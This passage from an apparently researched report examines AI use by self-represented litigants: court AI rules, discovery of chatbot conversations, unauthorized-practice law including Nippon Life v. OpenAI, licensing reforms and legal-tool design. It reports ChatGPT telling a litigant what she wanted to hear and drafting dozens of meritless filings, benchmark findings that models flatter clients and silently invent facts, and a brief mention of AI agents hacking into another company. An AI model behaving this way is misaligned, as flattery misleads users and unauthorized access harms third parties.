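There is little evidence on whether any of these rules reduces fabricated citations. The Eastern District of Texas already had a rule on AI when it announced a revision to take effect in December 2025. According to Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*, the court was seeing "an increasing number of filings" from people who had not checked the AI's work. The earlier rule had not solved the problem, but since more people were using AI, the number might have risen faster without it.

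National trends are no more informative. In 2026, the number of rules grew while Charlotin's count of decisions about fabricated citations fell, but he attributes the drop mainly to better AI models. If he is right, rules that courts wrote for the chatbots of 2023 now impose burdens to prevent a problem that is shrinking anyway.

No one has shown how often the rules deter valid claims. In Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*, the scholar Grossman predicts that people will avoid AI if judges tell them to keep every prompt. Paul Grimm, a retired judge, expects lawyers who work in several courts to make mistakes because the orders differ. Both were speaking about lawyers. A self-represented litigant usually has only one case and one set of rules to learn, but is less likely to find or understand them.

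Researchers could test the rules without running an experiment, because many federal districts assign cases to judges largely at random, and some districts have judges with different AI orders. They could compare how often self-represented litigants before each judge cite fabricated cases, miss deadlines or give up. To find out whether the rules deter people from suing, researchers would need to compare whole districts before and after a rule took effect, because plaintiffs learn who their judge is only after they file.

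### Rules in other countries

In England and Wales, a person who files a claim or defence signs a statement of truth, and a judge can punish a false statement as contempt of court if the person did not honestly believe it. The statement of truth concerns facts, so it does not directly cover citations of made-up cases, though judges can penalise those in other ways.

Canada's Federal Court has gone further by requiring parties to declare in the first paragraph of a document if AI generated any of its content. The court's notice, updated in May 2024, covers self-represented litigants and states that the declaration alone will not count against them. The Texas rule does not address that risk, which is one of the main risks of disclosure.

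In Australia, the Supreme Court of Queensland issued a practice direction in 2025 on the accuracy of references. According to Eperoto's *Generative AI Guidelines*, submissions must name the person responsible for them, and lawyers must verify their citations. Failure to comply can lead to a costs order or refusal of the document. This places the greatest burden on lawyers, who are best able to check citations.

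### Whether opponents can read a litigant's chatbot conversations

Someone who wants good advice from a chatbot has to tell it the facts that hurt their case. A tenant might write that the landlord's notice did arrive, or that they spent the rent money on a car. If the landlord could demand a copy of the conversation, the tenant would have reason to leave such facts out, and the chatbot's advice would be worse.

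In US law, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between clients and lawyers, so it is of little use to someone without a lawyer. Work-product protection covers material that a party prepares for a lawsuit, but a court can order disclosure if the opponent has a substantial need for the material and no reasonable way to get the equivalent. The protection does not extend to the underlying facts, so a landlord's lawyer could still ask a tenant under oath whether a notice arrived.

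On 10 February 2026, two federal judges reached opposite results on whether litigants must disclose their conversations with AI. In Michigan, Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer without a lawyer, and the company demanded all documents and information about her use of AI in the case. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused the demand in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc* (2026). He found that work-product protection covers self-represented litigants and that Warner had not given it up by using ChatGPT. A party normally loses the protection by disclosing material to an opponent or in a way that makes an opponent likely to get it, and Patti wrote that AI programs are "tools, not persons". He also let the company keep its internal investigation reports private.

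Bradley Heppner, who had lawyers defending him against fraud charges in New York, used Claude on his own to prepare about 31 documents on his defence. Federal agents seized them from his home, and in *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) held that prosecutors could read them. Attorney-client privilege did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer and its privacy policy allowed Anthropic, the company that runs it, to share users' data. Work-product protection did not cover the documents either, because Heppner's lawyers had not asked for them and they did not reveal the lawyers' strategy.

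The difference between the cases matters for people without lawyers. In March, Maritza Dominguez Braswell explained in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026) that a self-represented person is both the party and the advocate, so there is no separate lawyer who could have directed the work. She added that the federal civil rule expressly protects material a party prepares. In *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, law professors Roth and Wexler (2026) go further and argue that Rakoff was wrong even about Heppner, because the criminal rule also covers documents that defendants make themselves. Rakoff had considered that rule but found it applied only to pretrial discovery, not to papers seized under a warrant.

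Most later civil rulings have followed Warner's case. In June, a New York state judge blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for a self-represented defendant's prompts, but also warned him about how he was using AI, according to Lewis Brisbois' *Subpoena For AI Prompts Of Pro Se Civil Litigant Denied* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) summarises an October ruling by a federal judge in Florida, who held that a party could claim protection for its AI conversations, but only with evidence about each document instead of a blanket claim. A layperson could need many hours to prove that each of hundreds of chats was preparation for a lawsuit.

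The protection also has gaps. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* describes a Michigan case in which a self-represented plaintiff kept ChatGPT open while answering questions under oath. When the other side asked about it, she claimed attorney-client privilege, and the judge barred her from using ChatGPT. Roth and Wexler note that the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, has denied work-product protection to material that clients prepare themselves. By Baker Donelson's count, courts issued at least eight rulings on AI conversations in about four months, but no appeals court had reviewed any of them.

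Even an unsuccessful demand makes work for the person who has to resist it. Warner had to oppose the company's motion in writing, after its lawyers had put her through "an inordinate amount of questioning" about AI. In response to the New York ruling, the law firm Lewis Brisbois advised litigators to make narrower requests, and it expects "more demands and more motion practice". Here, a represented side is filing more because its opponent used AI, which is what would have to happen in an arms race. Few rulings are known, though, and lawyers will have less reason to make these demands if judges keep rejecting them.

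A restriction on uploading documents may matter more than the demands for conversations. In Morgan's discrimination case, Dominguez Braswell barred both sides from putting confidential material into an AI tool unless the contract stops the provider from training on the material or sharing it unnecessarily, and lets the user delete it. She acknowledged that this rules out most, if not all, free and cheap chatbots and disadvantages people without lawyers. She also ordered Morgan to name any AI tool he had used with the company's confidential information. Her concern about confidentiality was legitimate, since such files can contain other employees' medical or financial details.

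The burden could be large. Warner's former employer gave her nearly 4,000 pages in one set of documents, which would take over 130 hours to read at two minutes a page. If a company marked all such pages confidential, its lawyers could search them with an approved AI product while the plaintiff read them by hand. Dominguez Braswell therefore warned both sides against marking too much as confidential.

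Most tenants and debt defendants face less risk, because their cases are in state courts, usually end quickly and involve few documents. The rulings are less clear about people who have a lawyer for only part of a case. A tenant might meet a legal aid lawyer once, then use a chatbot alone for the next month. A judge could treat that tenant like Warner, who represented herself, or like Heppner, who acted without his lawyers. Roth and Wexler would let such a person claim attorney-client privilege by showing that they needed the chatbot to get the lawyer's help, for example to organise the facts before a meeting.

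## Laws against practising law without a licence

A tenant who signs an answer must follow the court's rules on its contents, and anyone who helps write it must follow licensing law. US states generally prohibit the unauthorized practice of law, which means giving legal advice or representing someone without a licence. People may act for themselves, but Kalish explains in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (2026) that this exception covers nobody else. Even a friend who advises the tenant for free can break the law.

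### What the laws prohibit and who enforces them

The prohibition was once narrower. New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise law in 1842, and Indiana extended it to every voter in 1851. Other states were stricter. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a court paper signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent, citing the need to protect people from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Later in the century, companies began competing with lawyers by doing legal work without them, and in 1917 Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services. People still argue over whether such laws protect clients or lawyers' income.

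In Illinois, practising law includes preparing court papers and giving "all advice to clients" on legal matters. In New York, it includes legal advice "directed to particular clients" but not publications that explain the law to readers in general, according to Kaplan (2026) in *Memorandum Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss and Order*, a federal court ruling. In 1967, New York's highest court held that a self-help book on estate law was not legal practice, even though it contained sample forms and advice on filling them in.

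New York can enforce its rules against unlicensed practice through civil suits, criminal charges and contempt of court. Illinois treats unlicensed practice as contempt, and federal courts can discipline people who practise before them without a licence. In many states, the bar or the state's highest court investigates complaints.

### One tenant's question

Suppose the tenant whose ceiling collapsed asks for help: "I moved out and stopped paying rent, and now my landlord is suing me. What should I do?" New York's test would sort the possible answers roughly like this:

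| Answer | Information or advice |
|---|---|
| "You need to file an answer by the deadline in the summons. Here is the form." | Information |
| "Tenants can sometimes defend a rent case by showing that the home was unfit to live in." | Information |
| "Tenants tick this box if the landlord knew about a serious defect and did not repair it." | Information, but close to the line |
| "Tick this box, because you reported the leak in March and nobody came." | Advice |
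| "Turn down the landlord's offer. You have a good case." | Advice |

The fourth answer applies the third answer's general rule for tenants to this tenant's case. He needs it most because it tells him which box fits his case. The Los Angeles court clerk who holds back from helping with forms has to stop after the third answer. Court staff also have to stay neutral, and telling one side which defence to raise would help it against the other.

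Legal-help tools often don't tell people what to file. For example, the referral chatbot that Stanford Law School is building with the Los Angeles court will suggest places to get help instead.

General chatbots don't fit the distinction well. The 1967 book gave every reader the same text, but a chatbot writes a new answer based on each person's facts, as a lawyer would. It will usually give the tenant all five answers if he asks for them. A federal court in Chicago is now considering whether that counts as practising law and, if so, who is practising it.

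### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance with Nippon Life through her employer. The insurer stopped her payments in 2021, and she hired lawyers and sued. In January 2024 she accepted a settlement and gave up any further claims. A year later, she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her she couldn't.

The rest comes mainly from the complaint that Nippon Life (2026) filed against OpenAI on 4 March. Dela Torre uploaded her lawyer's reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT answered that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case, arguing that the lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. A judge denied the motion in February 2025 because "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

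She also filed 21 other motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in that case. In March 2025 she added Nippon Life to a second lawsuit, where she filed nearly 60 more papers. In one she cited a case that does not exist, and in another she demanded medical proof from the insurer's lawyer, who had been hurt in an accident, after the judge had given him extra time.

Nippon Life says all this cost it about $300,000, or roughly $3,400 per filing. It gives no breakdown, and some of the money may have gone to an arbitration it had also started against her. It wants OpenAI to reimburse the $300,000 and pay $10 million in punitive damages, and it wants a court order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

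The insurer, Nippon Life, alleges that OpenAI deliberately led Dela Torre to break the settlement, helped her to abuse the court process, and practised law without a licence. The first claim requires proof that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intended her to break it, which will be hard to prove because the company did not know her. Nippon Life argues that OpenAI knew about the settlement because she had described it to ChatGPT.

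OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case in May. It argued that ChatGPT "is not a person" and uses no legal knowledge or skill, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. It also argued that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use a tool to do it, and that the judge in her own cases could deal with any bad arguments. OpenAI pointed out that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice.

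Nippon Life replied that OpenAI is responsible for its product even if ChatGPT is only a tool. It argued that OpenAI's intent lay in how it trained the model, and alleged that the company knew of the chats through its monitoring. It later cited OpenAI's account of an incident in which AI agents hacked into another company. In that account, OpenAI called the agents "hyperfocused" on their goal. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

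Kalish thinks OpenAI contradicts itself by praising ChatGPT's help to litigants while denying that it can know or intend anything. Those positions are easier to reconcile than he suggests, since a legal textbook is also useful without knowledge or intent. But ChatGPT, unlike a textbook, can draft a motion for a named person's case, and Illinois counts preparing court papers as legal practice. The licensing claim therefore has the widest consequences of the claims in the case. If Nippon Life wins on it, most of what a chatbot does for a self-represented litigant in Illinois could be illegal, including helping the tenant with his answer.

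The judge may never reach that question, because Nippon Life sued under the older Illinois law, which legislators wrote for unlicensed individuals, rather than the 1917 ban on corporations. If the judge decides that the older law doesn't apply to a company's software, another opponent could still sue under the 1917 ban.

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* treats the dispute as a product liability case. It argues that the design was at fault, and that designers should prevent the system from crossing from legal information into unauthorized practice. This might have kept ChatGPT from drafting Dela Torre's motions. It would also have kept the tenant from getting the fourth answer, unless the designer could tell a settled claim from an open one.

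### DoNotPay and promises about AI lawyers

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, has acted against a legal AI company without having to decide what counts as practising law. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024, the commission accused it of deceiving customers, alleging that it had neither tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer nor hired lawyers to check the results.

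DoNotPay settled, and the commission's final order in February 2025 required it to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence for the claim.

This approach leaves useful tools on the market and gives companies a reason to test them, but it does little about a chatbot whose provider never promised legal skill. Nobody told Dela Torre that ChatGPT was a lawyer, and OpenAI told her in its terms not to rely on it as one.

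### Upsolve v. James

Upsolve, a nonprofit, wants to help New Yorkers fill in the tick-box answer to a debt suit. It would train volunteers who are not lawyers, such as the Reverend John Udo-Okon, to give free advice on whether to respond and which defences to raise. The volunteers would follow a 12-page guide, approved by consumer law experts, that lists questions to ask about each box. They would refer people who already have a default judgment against them to other services, and suggest a lawyer to anyone who wants to countersue the collector. Upsolve would check afterwards that the advice matched the guide.

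All of this is illegal in New York because the volunteers would advise particular people. In January 2022, Upsolve and Udo-Okon sued the state's attorney general, Letitia James, arguing that the law violates their freedom of speech. The first judge, Paul Crotty, temporarily blocked the state from enforcing the law against them. He found that it restricts speech based on content, and such laws rarely survive in court.

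In September 2025, the federal appeals court for New York overturned that order. It agreed that the law restricts speech but held that it is neutral about content, so the state has to pass an easier test. It must show that the law serves an important interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary.

Judge Lewis Kaplan applied the easier test in March 2026 and dismissed the case. Bloomberg Law's *New York Defeats Debt Counseling Group's Free Speech Lawsuit* (2026) reports that he found the state has a substantial interest in protecting people from incompetent or unethical representation, and that its rules are narrow enough. Under this test, a law's validity depends on the overall problem it addresses rather than on how much it helps in one case. Upsolve's safeguards therefore count for less than they would if a judge were asking only whether this programme was safe.

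The Supreme Court declined to hear Upsolve's case, which is now back at the appeals court. Manhattan Institute's *Amicus Brief*, which supports Upsolve, says the important question there is whether the state needs evidence that the advice harms anyone. Kaplan ruled before either side had to prove its facts, so the case has produced no finding on whether Upsolve's volunteers give good advice. New York already lets law students who have completed two semesters practise under a legal aid organisation's supervision, which suggests the state could supervise trained volunteers too.

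Another ruling may help Upsolve. In March 2026, the Supreme Court decided 8–1 in *Chiles v. Salazar* that Colorado's ban on "conversion therapy" violated therapists' freedom of speech. The Institute for Justice, which represents Upsolve, argues that states cannot require a licence for any job that consists of speaking, including a lawyer's. But Reason's *Does the First Amendment protect the right to practice therapy* (2026) explains that courts distinguish between laws that target a message and laws that are neutral about it. Colorado banned one kind of therapy, while a licensing law limits who may give advice, whatever the advice is. Courts are divided on licences for therapists. One therapist lost her challenge in New York but won in Washington, D.C., where an appeal is pending.

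If Upsolve wins, the ruling would protect trained people who use a fixed guide to give free advice. An AI company would still have to show that its software's answers deserve the same protection.

### Licensing experiments and bills on AI

Utah and Arizona have loosened their rules the most. In 2020, Utah's Supreme Court began a supervised trial that lets companies offer legal services using software or non-lawyer staff, provided the companies report complaints. Arizona has allowed non-lawyers to own law firms since 2021. It also licenses paraprofessionals, who can represent people in certain kinds of case. Washington State's Supreme Court approved a trial similar to Utah's in December 2024.

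Utah's early reports recorded roughly one complaint of harm for every few thousand services, and a 2022 Stanford review led by David Engstrom found little sign of serious harm in either state. These findings are reassuring about obvious failures, such as a company taking a client's money and filing nothing, but less so about bad advice, because a client who never learns of a missed defence will not complain about it. The complaint rate is also hard to interpret without the rate for lawyers doing the same work.

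Looser rules do not guarantee help for tenants. In February 2025 Arizona licensed a law firm owned by the accounting company KPMG, whose customers are businesses. Utah has since tightened its entry requirements, and many participants have left.

Some states exempt software from these laws. In 1999, after a judge had banned a legal form program, Texas changed its law so that selling legal software does not count as practising law if the product clearly warns that it does not replace a lawyer's advice. Extending that exemption to chatbots would be cheap and quick, but almost any product could qualify by adding a warning, however poor its advice. Certification would be stricter. A state could test a tool on a few hundred eviction answers, approve it for that task, and withdraw the approval if the error rate rose. Companies would have to repeat the tests whenever they changed the model, which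 now happens every few months.

By contrast, a New York bill would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. A chatbot that poses as a lawyer is dangerous because people may stop looking for a real one. But banning this would not by itself help someone like Dela Torre, who knew she was using a chatbot.

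It matters who can sue the provider. If users can, a tenant who loses a home because of wrong advice might get compensation, and the provider has a reason to make its answers accurate. If opponents can, as Nippon Life hopes to, the provider has a reason to stop helping with litigation altogether. Suppose one in 10,000 people who use a chatbot for a lawsuit runs up $300,000 in costs for the other side. Making the provider pay would cost it an average of $30 per person, and free users bring in no subscription fees to cover that. Its safest response would be to stop drafting court papers for everyone, including the other 9,999. Courts can already penalise people who file abusively, but the penalty seldom covers everything the opponent spent, and it did not in the case with the $66,000 award.

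### England and Wales

In English law, by contrast, the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six kinds of work for authorised people, including speaking for someone in court and conducting a case on their behalf. Legal advice is not one of them, so a charity, a neighbour or a software company can tell a tenant which defence to raise. Grapple, the employment claims platform, can therefore operate without being a law firm.

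Clients of unregulated advisers have weaker protection when the adviser gets things wrong. They can still use consumer law, but they cannot take a complaint to the Legal Ombudsman, and the adviser may have no insurance.

A company needs authorisation to run cases. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield, an AI firm that helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. Its letters demanding payment start at £2. The client has to approve each step, the system does not suggest case law, and named solicitors are responsible for its mistakes.

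Garfield's approval shows that a regulator can hold someone responsible for an AI system's legal work without banning it. But Garfield's customers are creditors. A small business that could never afford a solicitor to chase a £600 invoice can now chase it, which evens things up if the money is owed. The low price also makes weak claims cheaper to bring, and licensing doesn't change that. The defendant can at least get free advice from anyone willing to give it, unlike a defendant in New York.

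### Whether the prohibition protects people

Clients usually cannot tell good legal advice from bad, so a licence gives them some assurance before they rely on a lawyer's advice. Lawyers have to pass exams, keep confidences and avoid conflicts of interest, and they can lose their licence. Upsolve's volunteers would promise to follow the rules on confidences and conflicts. But their clients would have to sign a form acknowledging that neither the volunteer nor the programme accepts liability for the outcome, so someone who lost a case because of a volunteer's advice might have no remedy.

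Dela Torre's story is the best example of the harm licensing is meant to prevent. If the complaint is accurate, her lawyer advised her correctly, and she replaced him with a chatbot that gave her the answers she wanted.

Most debt defendants are in a different position, because they have no lawyer to replace and usually lose by default judgment. Suppose 100 people are sued over debts and 20 have a good defence. If 90 percent default, about 18 good defences are lost. If volunteers advised all 100 and made a serious mistake in one case out of ten, about two would be lost. Banning the volunteers would therefore lose about 16 more good defences than it saved. The other 80 people might gain little from advice, or pay a filing fee for nothing, but the volunteers' mistakes would have to be very common before the ban did more good than harm.

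The same comparison applies to AI, although a chatbot follows no fixed guide and nobody checks its advice afterwards. Licensing is easier to justify for people who would otherwise see a lawyer than for people who would otherwise get no help. A single rule for both groups protects the first but leaves the second worse off. It also shields lawyers from competition, though they have little income to protect in debt cases because so few defendants could hire them.

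### Whether strict rules hold back specialist tools

Critics of licensing laws often argue that the laws block careful tools while leaving people to use general chatbots. Upsolve's experience supports this argument. It designed a narrow programme with expert review and follow-up, asked a court for permission, and has been in litigation for nearly five years. During that time, anyone in New York could ask ChatGPT which boxes to tick. Upsolve uses human volunteers, but software that followed the same guide would raise a similar problem as soon as it told a particular user what to do.

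OpenAI can also afford to defend a $10 million lawsuit more easily than a nonprofit can. To avoid such a lawsuit, a small developer has to study the law in every state or keep its product's answers general, which makes the product less useful than the chatbot it competes with.

But the rules have not kept specialist tools off the market. In *Courtroom5 Launches ChatGPT Enterprise Plugin to Help People Facing Court*, Ebron (2026) announced that her company's free app inside ChatGPT offers guidance on civil cases in all 50 states. Upsolve reaches more than 150,000 people a month with free online education. DoNotPay sold its service for years before a consumer protection agency penalised it. Lack of money may hold back specialist tools as much as the law does, since people who cannot pay a lawyer cannot pay much for software either.

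The rules seem to affect what these tools tell people more than whether they exist. To test this, researchers could give the same tenant's facts to a range of tools in New York, Utah and Arizona, and have housing lawyers check which ones reach the fourth answer in the table and how often it is right. If specialist tools reach that answer in Utah but not in New York, while general chatbots answer the same way everywhere, that would support the critics.

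## Ways to help one side without raising costs for the other

When an AI tool may lawfully tell a tenant what to file, how it does so can affect how much work the landlord and the court have to do. The same is true of how courts design forms, set fees and adopt AI themselves.

### Checking the claim before anyone files

A hopeless claim costs the other side nothing if the plaintiff never files it. Schwartz (2026), in *Can AI reduce the work it creates?*, therefore proposes a tool that checks a complaint before the plaintiff files it and flags missing facts or legal elements. In California, where Schwartz is a judge, some motions to dismiss concern faults that the plaintiff could have fixed in advance.

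Community Legal Education Ontario (CLEO), a Canadian legal information body, is building something close to this. Its Guided Pathways are online interviews that turn a person's answers into court documents. Since late 2024, CLEO has been testing an AI assistant that rewrites the documents and asks follow-up questions. Bornmann, Hills and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI*, describe three sets of questions. The Claim Checker compares the user's account with an expert checklist of what the claim requires, and the Story Checker looks for gaps in it. The Evidence Checker will ask for missing proof, but the team has put off developing it. Users make the changes in their own words, and the assistant does not give legal advice.

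The team ran more than 300 tests on invented family and small claims cases. Some testers added spelling mistakes or left questions blank, as real users might. The assistant's documents were clearer and more persuasive than the originals, and reviewers examined roughly 140 follow-up questions and judged them all safe enough to ask. But the assistant sometimes dropped or distorted an important fact, so the team added a feature that marks its changes for the user to check. The Law Foundation of Ontario paid for the work. The public could not yet use the assistant when the team reported in November 2025, so the tests do not show how it affects real cases.

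CLEO's questions help people strengthen a claim, and Bornmann and colleagues do not describe the assistant advising anyone to drop one. If a user suing over unpaid work cannot say what the customer agreed to pay, the Claim Checker could explain that the claim will probably fail. Without such a warning, the Claim Checker may only make a weak claim more persuasive and more expensive to defeat.

AI may also be bad at telling people that their case is weak, and a check on whether a claim is viable is useless if it simply agrees with the user. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models as lawyers in simulated consultations based on 461 Chinese and US court cases. A simulated client told a one-sided story, and the model could ask questions for up to ten turns before writing a legal memo. Models often accepted the client's view and built a favourable analysis on it. The best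 model, GPT-5.5, covered 84 percent of the relevant facts but asked only 58 percent of the questions that experts considered necessary, and it scored 0.56 out of 1 for legal reasoning. Models did worse when clients were deferential or reluctant to talk, and such clients probably need the most guidance. Newer models may score higher.

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) points out that most legal benchmarks supply facts an expert has already put in order, so they do not test how AI handles facts that no one has organized. The paper cites an experiment in which laypeople and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts. Retired judges, who did not know who had written each claim, rated the laypeople's lower overall. In another study it cites, AI models filled in missing facts without saying so and answered anyway 41 percent of the time. Asking for the facts directly in a guided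 interview reduces that risk, and CLEO's assistant worked best when it started from answers gathered this way.

### What the tool puts in the papers

Before the user files anything, a tool can look up each citation in a database, which would catch invented cases. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) describes a subtler error that this check would miss, where AI cites a real case for something the court never decided. To catch that, the tool has to show the passage it relies on. For many tenants and debt defendants, a safer design would leave out case law, because a standard answer mainly needs facts. Lawyers need citation checks too. LAist reported that in a 2023 Los Angeles eviction case, a landlord's lawyer filed a brief citing two cases that did not exist and others that had nothing to do with eviction. The judge noticed the errors, which a tenant without a lawyer might have missed.

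Length is harder to control, because a general chatbot may offer another document after finishing one. R. Rex Parris, the mayor of Lancaster, California, and a trial lawyer for nearly 40 years, used ChatGPT to draft his answer to a lawsuit. ChatGPT then offered three kinds of discovery request and generated them within minutes, he told Law360. If he had sent them, the other side would have had to respond to each. A legal-help tool could instead stop after the answer and offer discovery only when the user needs a particular document to prove a point.

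A tool could also suggest settling before costs build up. In California, a tenant who comes up with the overdue rent after the landlord has filed suit has no right to stay, according to Stanford Law School's *Should California Change its Eviction Laws?* A tool that proposed a payment plan on the day the landlord's notice arrived might prevent the lawsuit. But a user could agree to a bad deal, as the widower did when he promised $23,000 from the sale of his house, so the tool should first estimate what the claim is worth.

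Plaintiffs can usually take time to check a claim, but defendants have a short deadline. California tenants have ten court days to answer an eviction suit, according to the Legal Aid Foundation of Los Angeles' *Unlawful Detainer Answer How-To Guide* (2025). CalMatters (2022) reported that when the limit was five days, one tenant near Sacramento paid a lawyer $1,000 for help with his answer.

Tenant advocates and lawyers responded by building the Tenant Power Toolkit, an online tool that drafts an answer with the tenant's possible defences. It can also prepare requests for a fee waiver and a jury trial, and sometimes files and serves the papers itself, according to its page *After Filing*. Its page *Are you facing eviction or rent debt in California?* advertises workshops in Los Angeles and Oakland where tenants can get one-on-one help with the tool.

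Ezel's *File your eviction answer in 30 minutes, without a lawyer* advertises a $49 service that it says will extract the facts from the tenant's story, fill in the form and show which defences tenants in similar situations commonly raise. The page still gives the old five-day deadline for filing. That would only hurry most tenants, but one who read it on the seventh day might give up while there was still time to file.

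### Whether a tool can serve its user and spare the opponent

A tool that serves only its user will often save the opponent money too. A user gains nothing by paying $405 to file a claim that a judge will dismiss, or by irritating the judge with 47 repetitive pages. The two sides' interests conflict when a filing helps the user mainly because it costs the opponent money. For example, a jury request is lawful but can win a cheap settlement even for a tenant with no good defence. A tenant who learned that the tool had withheld a lawful advantage for the landlord's sake would have good reason to stop trusting it.

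Long-shot claims pose a similar problem, because a user who hears the true odds may still decide to file if enough money is at stake. Toolmakers can refuse to draft false statements or claims with no legal basis, as lawyers must. But if a document is lawful and helps the user, the court is better placed than the toolmaker to restrict it, because court rules bind both sides.

How the provider earns money also matters, because a company that charges by the month earns more from a long case, as a lawyer who charges by the hour does. A single fee for an answer avoids this. Someone must also pay when the tool makes a mistake. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) considers insurance as a way to spread the risk of flawed AI advice. A policy that covered only users could compensate a tenant who missed a deadline because of the tool, but not a landlord who paid to answer a baseless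 motion it produced.

### Forms, page limits, screening and fees

Standard forms limit the work for everyone, and the court pays to design them only once. On California Courts' *Answer—Unlawful Detainer* (2024), a four-page form, the tenant ticks the defences that apply and briefly states the facts supporting each one. A landlord's lawyer who has seen the form many times knows where to look. Some courts also help people complete it. Butte County Superior Court's *Eviction/Unlawful Detainer Tenant* links to a program that prepares the papers online and recommends that court self-help staff review them before filing. A form can still fail if people do not understand its boxes. It also may not limit length, since the California form lets tenants continue on extra sheets.

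Page limits can cut both sides' spending without changing either side's odds of winning, as in the earlier model. They are hardest on people who cannot write briefly, though AI is good at shortening a draft. A page limit on each document will not stop someone from filing more documents, so a court would also have to limit the number of motions or require permission after the first few. Judges would need to allow extra pages for people with sound but complicated claims.

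With early screening, a judge or court employee reads a complaint before the defendant has to respond, so the court bears the cost of reviewing it instead of the defendant. Federal judges already screen complaints from people who ask them to waive the filing fee, and must dismiss those that are frivolous or state no valid claim. This screening burdens poor plaintiffs in particular. It may also miss many of the new complaints, because most of the recent growth in self-represented suits came from people who paid the fee.

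AI could make screening cheap enough to cover everyone. A researcher at the National Center for State Courts told Law360 that at least one court already uses it to check automatically whether filings are sufficient. Flagging a missing signature carries little risk, but software that rejects a clumsily written complaint could end a sound case before anyone has heard it. Courts should instead return such complaints with an explanation and time to fix them.

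Filing fees deter small claims, even sound ones. Someone with a 60 percent chance of recovering a $600 deposit would recover $360 on average, which is less than the federal filing fee. Waivers protect the poorest people, but those who earn slightly too much to qualify pay in full. Fees for filing an answer are harder to justify, because defendants did not choose to be in court. A court that wanted to discourage escalation could make the answer free and charge both sides for every motion after the second.

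Cost orders make a party pay for work it has forced on the other side. Courts impose them after the opponent has spent the money. Like the British rule that the loser pays, they frighten people with modest savings more than people with none. Fees and cost orders therefore do the most harm to people with good claims and little money, while forms and page limits do the least. Judges could soften cost orders by imposing them only for conduct that continues after a warning.

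### Online dispute resolution and diversion

Online dispute resolution lets parties negotiate on a website, often with a human mediator. Courts in at least eight states offered it by 2020, according to Law360's *How Courts Can Use Generative AI To Help Pro Se Litigants*. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, told Law360 that online dispute resolution leads to "far more resolutions of cases". She now runs the American Arbitration Association, which provides such services. She also warned that one county's court may be able to afford a system while its neighbour has no technology budget.

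Stanford's Rhode Center, which studies the legal profession, is less impressed with the systems so far, saying that many have reproduced the court's old barriers online, failed to engage users, or operated separately from the court's main work. The center is designing a new system for the Los Angeles court with McCormack's association and the company ODR.com. *How to Harness AI for Justice* (2024) suggests that AI could eventually take over some of the mediator's work, which would save courts money. But settling quickly doesn't necessarily even up a case, because a debtor might agree online to pay a debt that the collector could not have proved. The system should therefore check the collector's documents before it invites offers.

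The same risk applies to diversion, which moves suitable cases out of the normal court process. The American Arbitration Association's *NCSC and AAA Launch AI-Enhanced Court Diversion Platform* (2025) announced a screening tool that the association built and launched with the National Center for State Courts. The tool uses AI to review each case file and make a preliminary assessment of whether the case is eligible. Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, is piloting it on credit card debt cases. The association's *Modernizing Court Operations* describes the tool as free and adaptable, and the National Center is prepared to offer it to other courts.

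The State Justice Institute's *AI Software Gives Boost to Diversion Programs* reports that Lancaster's programme had already cut the number of cases on the docket by more than half in early 2024, before the court tested the software. The drop is therefore not evidence of what AI adds. A smaller docket is also a poor measure of fairness. To judge fairness, the court would need to compare what diverted debtors agreed to pay with what the collectors' papers supported.

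### Notices and referrals

In Los Angeles, the Rhode Center and Stanford's Legal Design Lab are working with the court on several measures. Stanford University reports that Stanford Impact Labs is funding the tests with grants of up to three years. After that, the court will presumably have to pay for any tools it keeps.

Bernal and Caspi (2026), in *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court*, registered a trial covering 20,000 cases to test changes to the notice that the court sends to every tenant facing eviction. The new notice uses plain language, and some versions link to the case documents or to an online tool for filing an answer. The last digit of the case number determines which of five notices a tenant gets and whether the tenant also gets text-message reminders.

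About 40 percent of tenants file an answer under the current notice. The trial should be able to detect a rise as small as 3.1 percentage points from a new notice and 1.9 points from the texts. Los Angeles County had about 47,000 eviction cases in 2023, so a 3.1-point rise would mean roughly 1,450 more answers a year. The researchers will also track default judgments, eviction orders and how long each case takes, but they do not plan to measure what landlords spend. They scheduled the notices for April to September 2026 and have not yet posted results.

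*Tenant information frictions and default judgments in eviction court* (Bi, 2026) reports preliminary results from a smaller trial in Philadelphia. Bi planned to divide 4,500 eviction filings into three groups. Tenants in the first group got no messages, those in the second got texts with the time and place of their hearing, and those in the third were also told that tenants who appear tend to do better.

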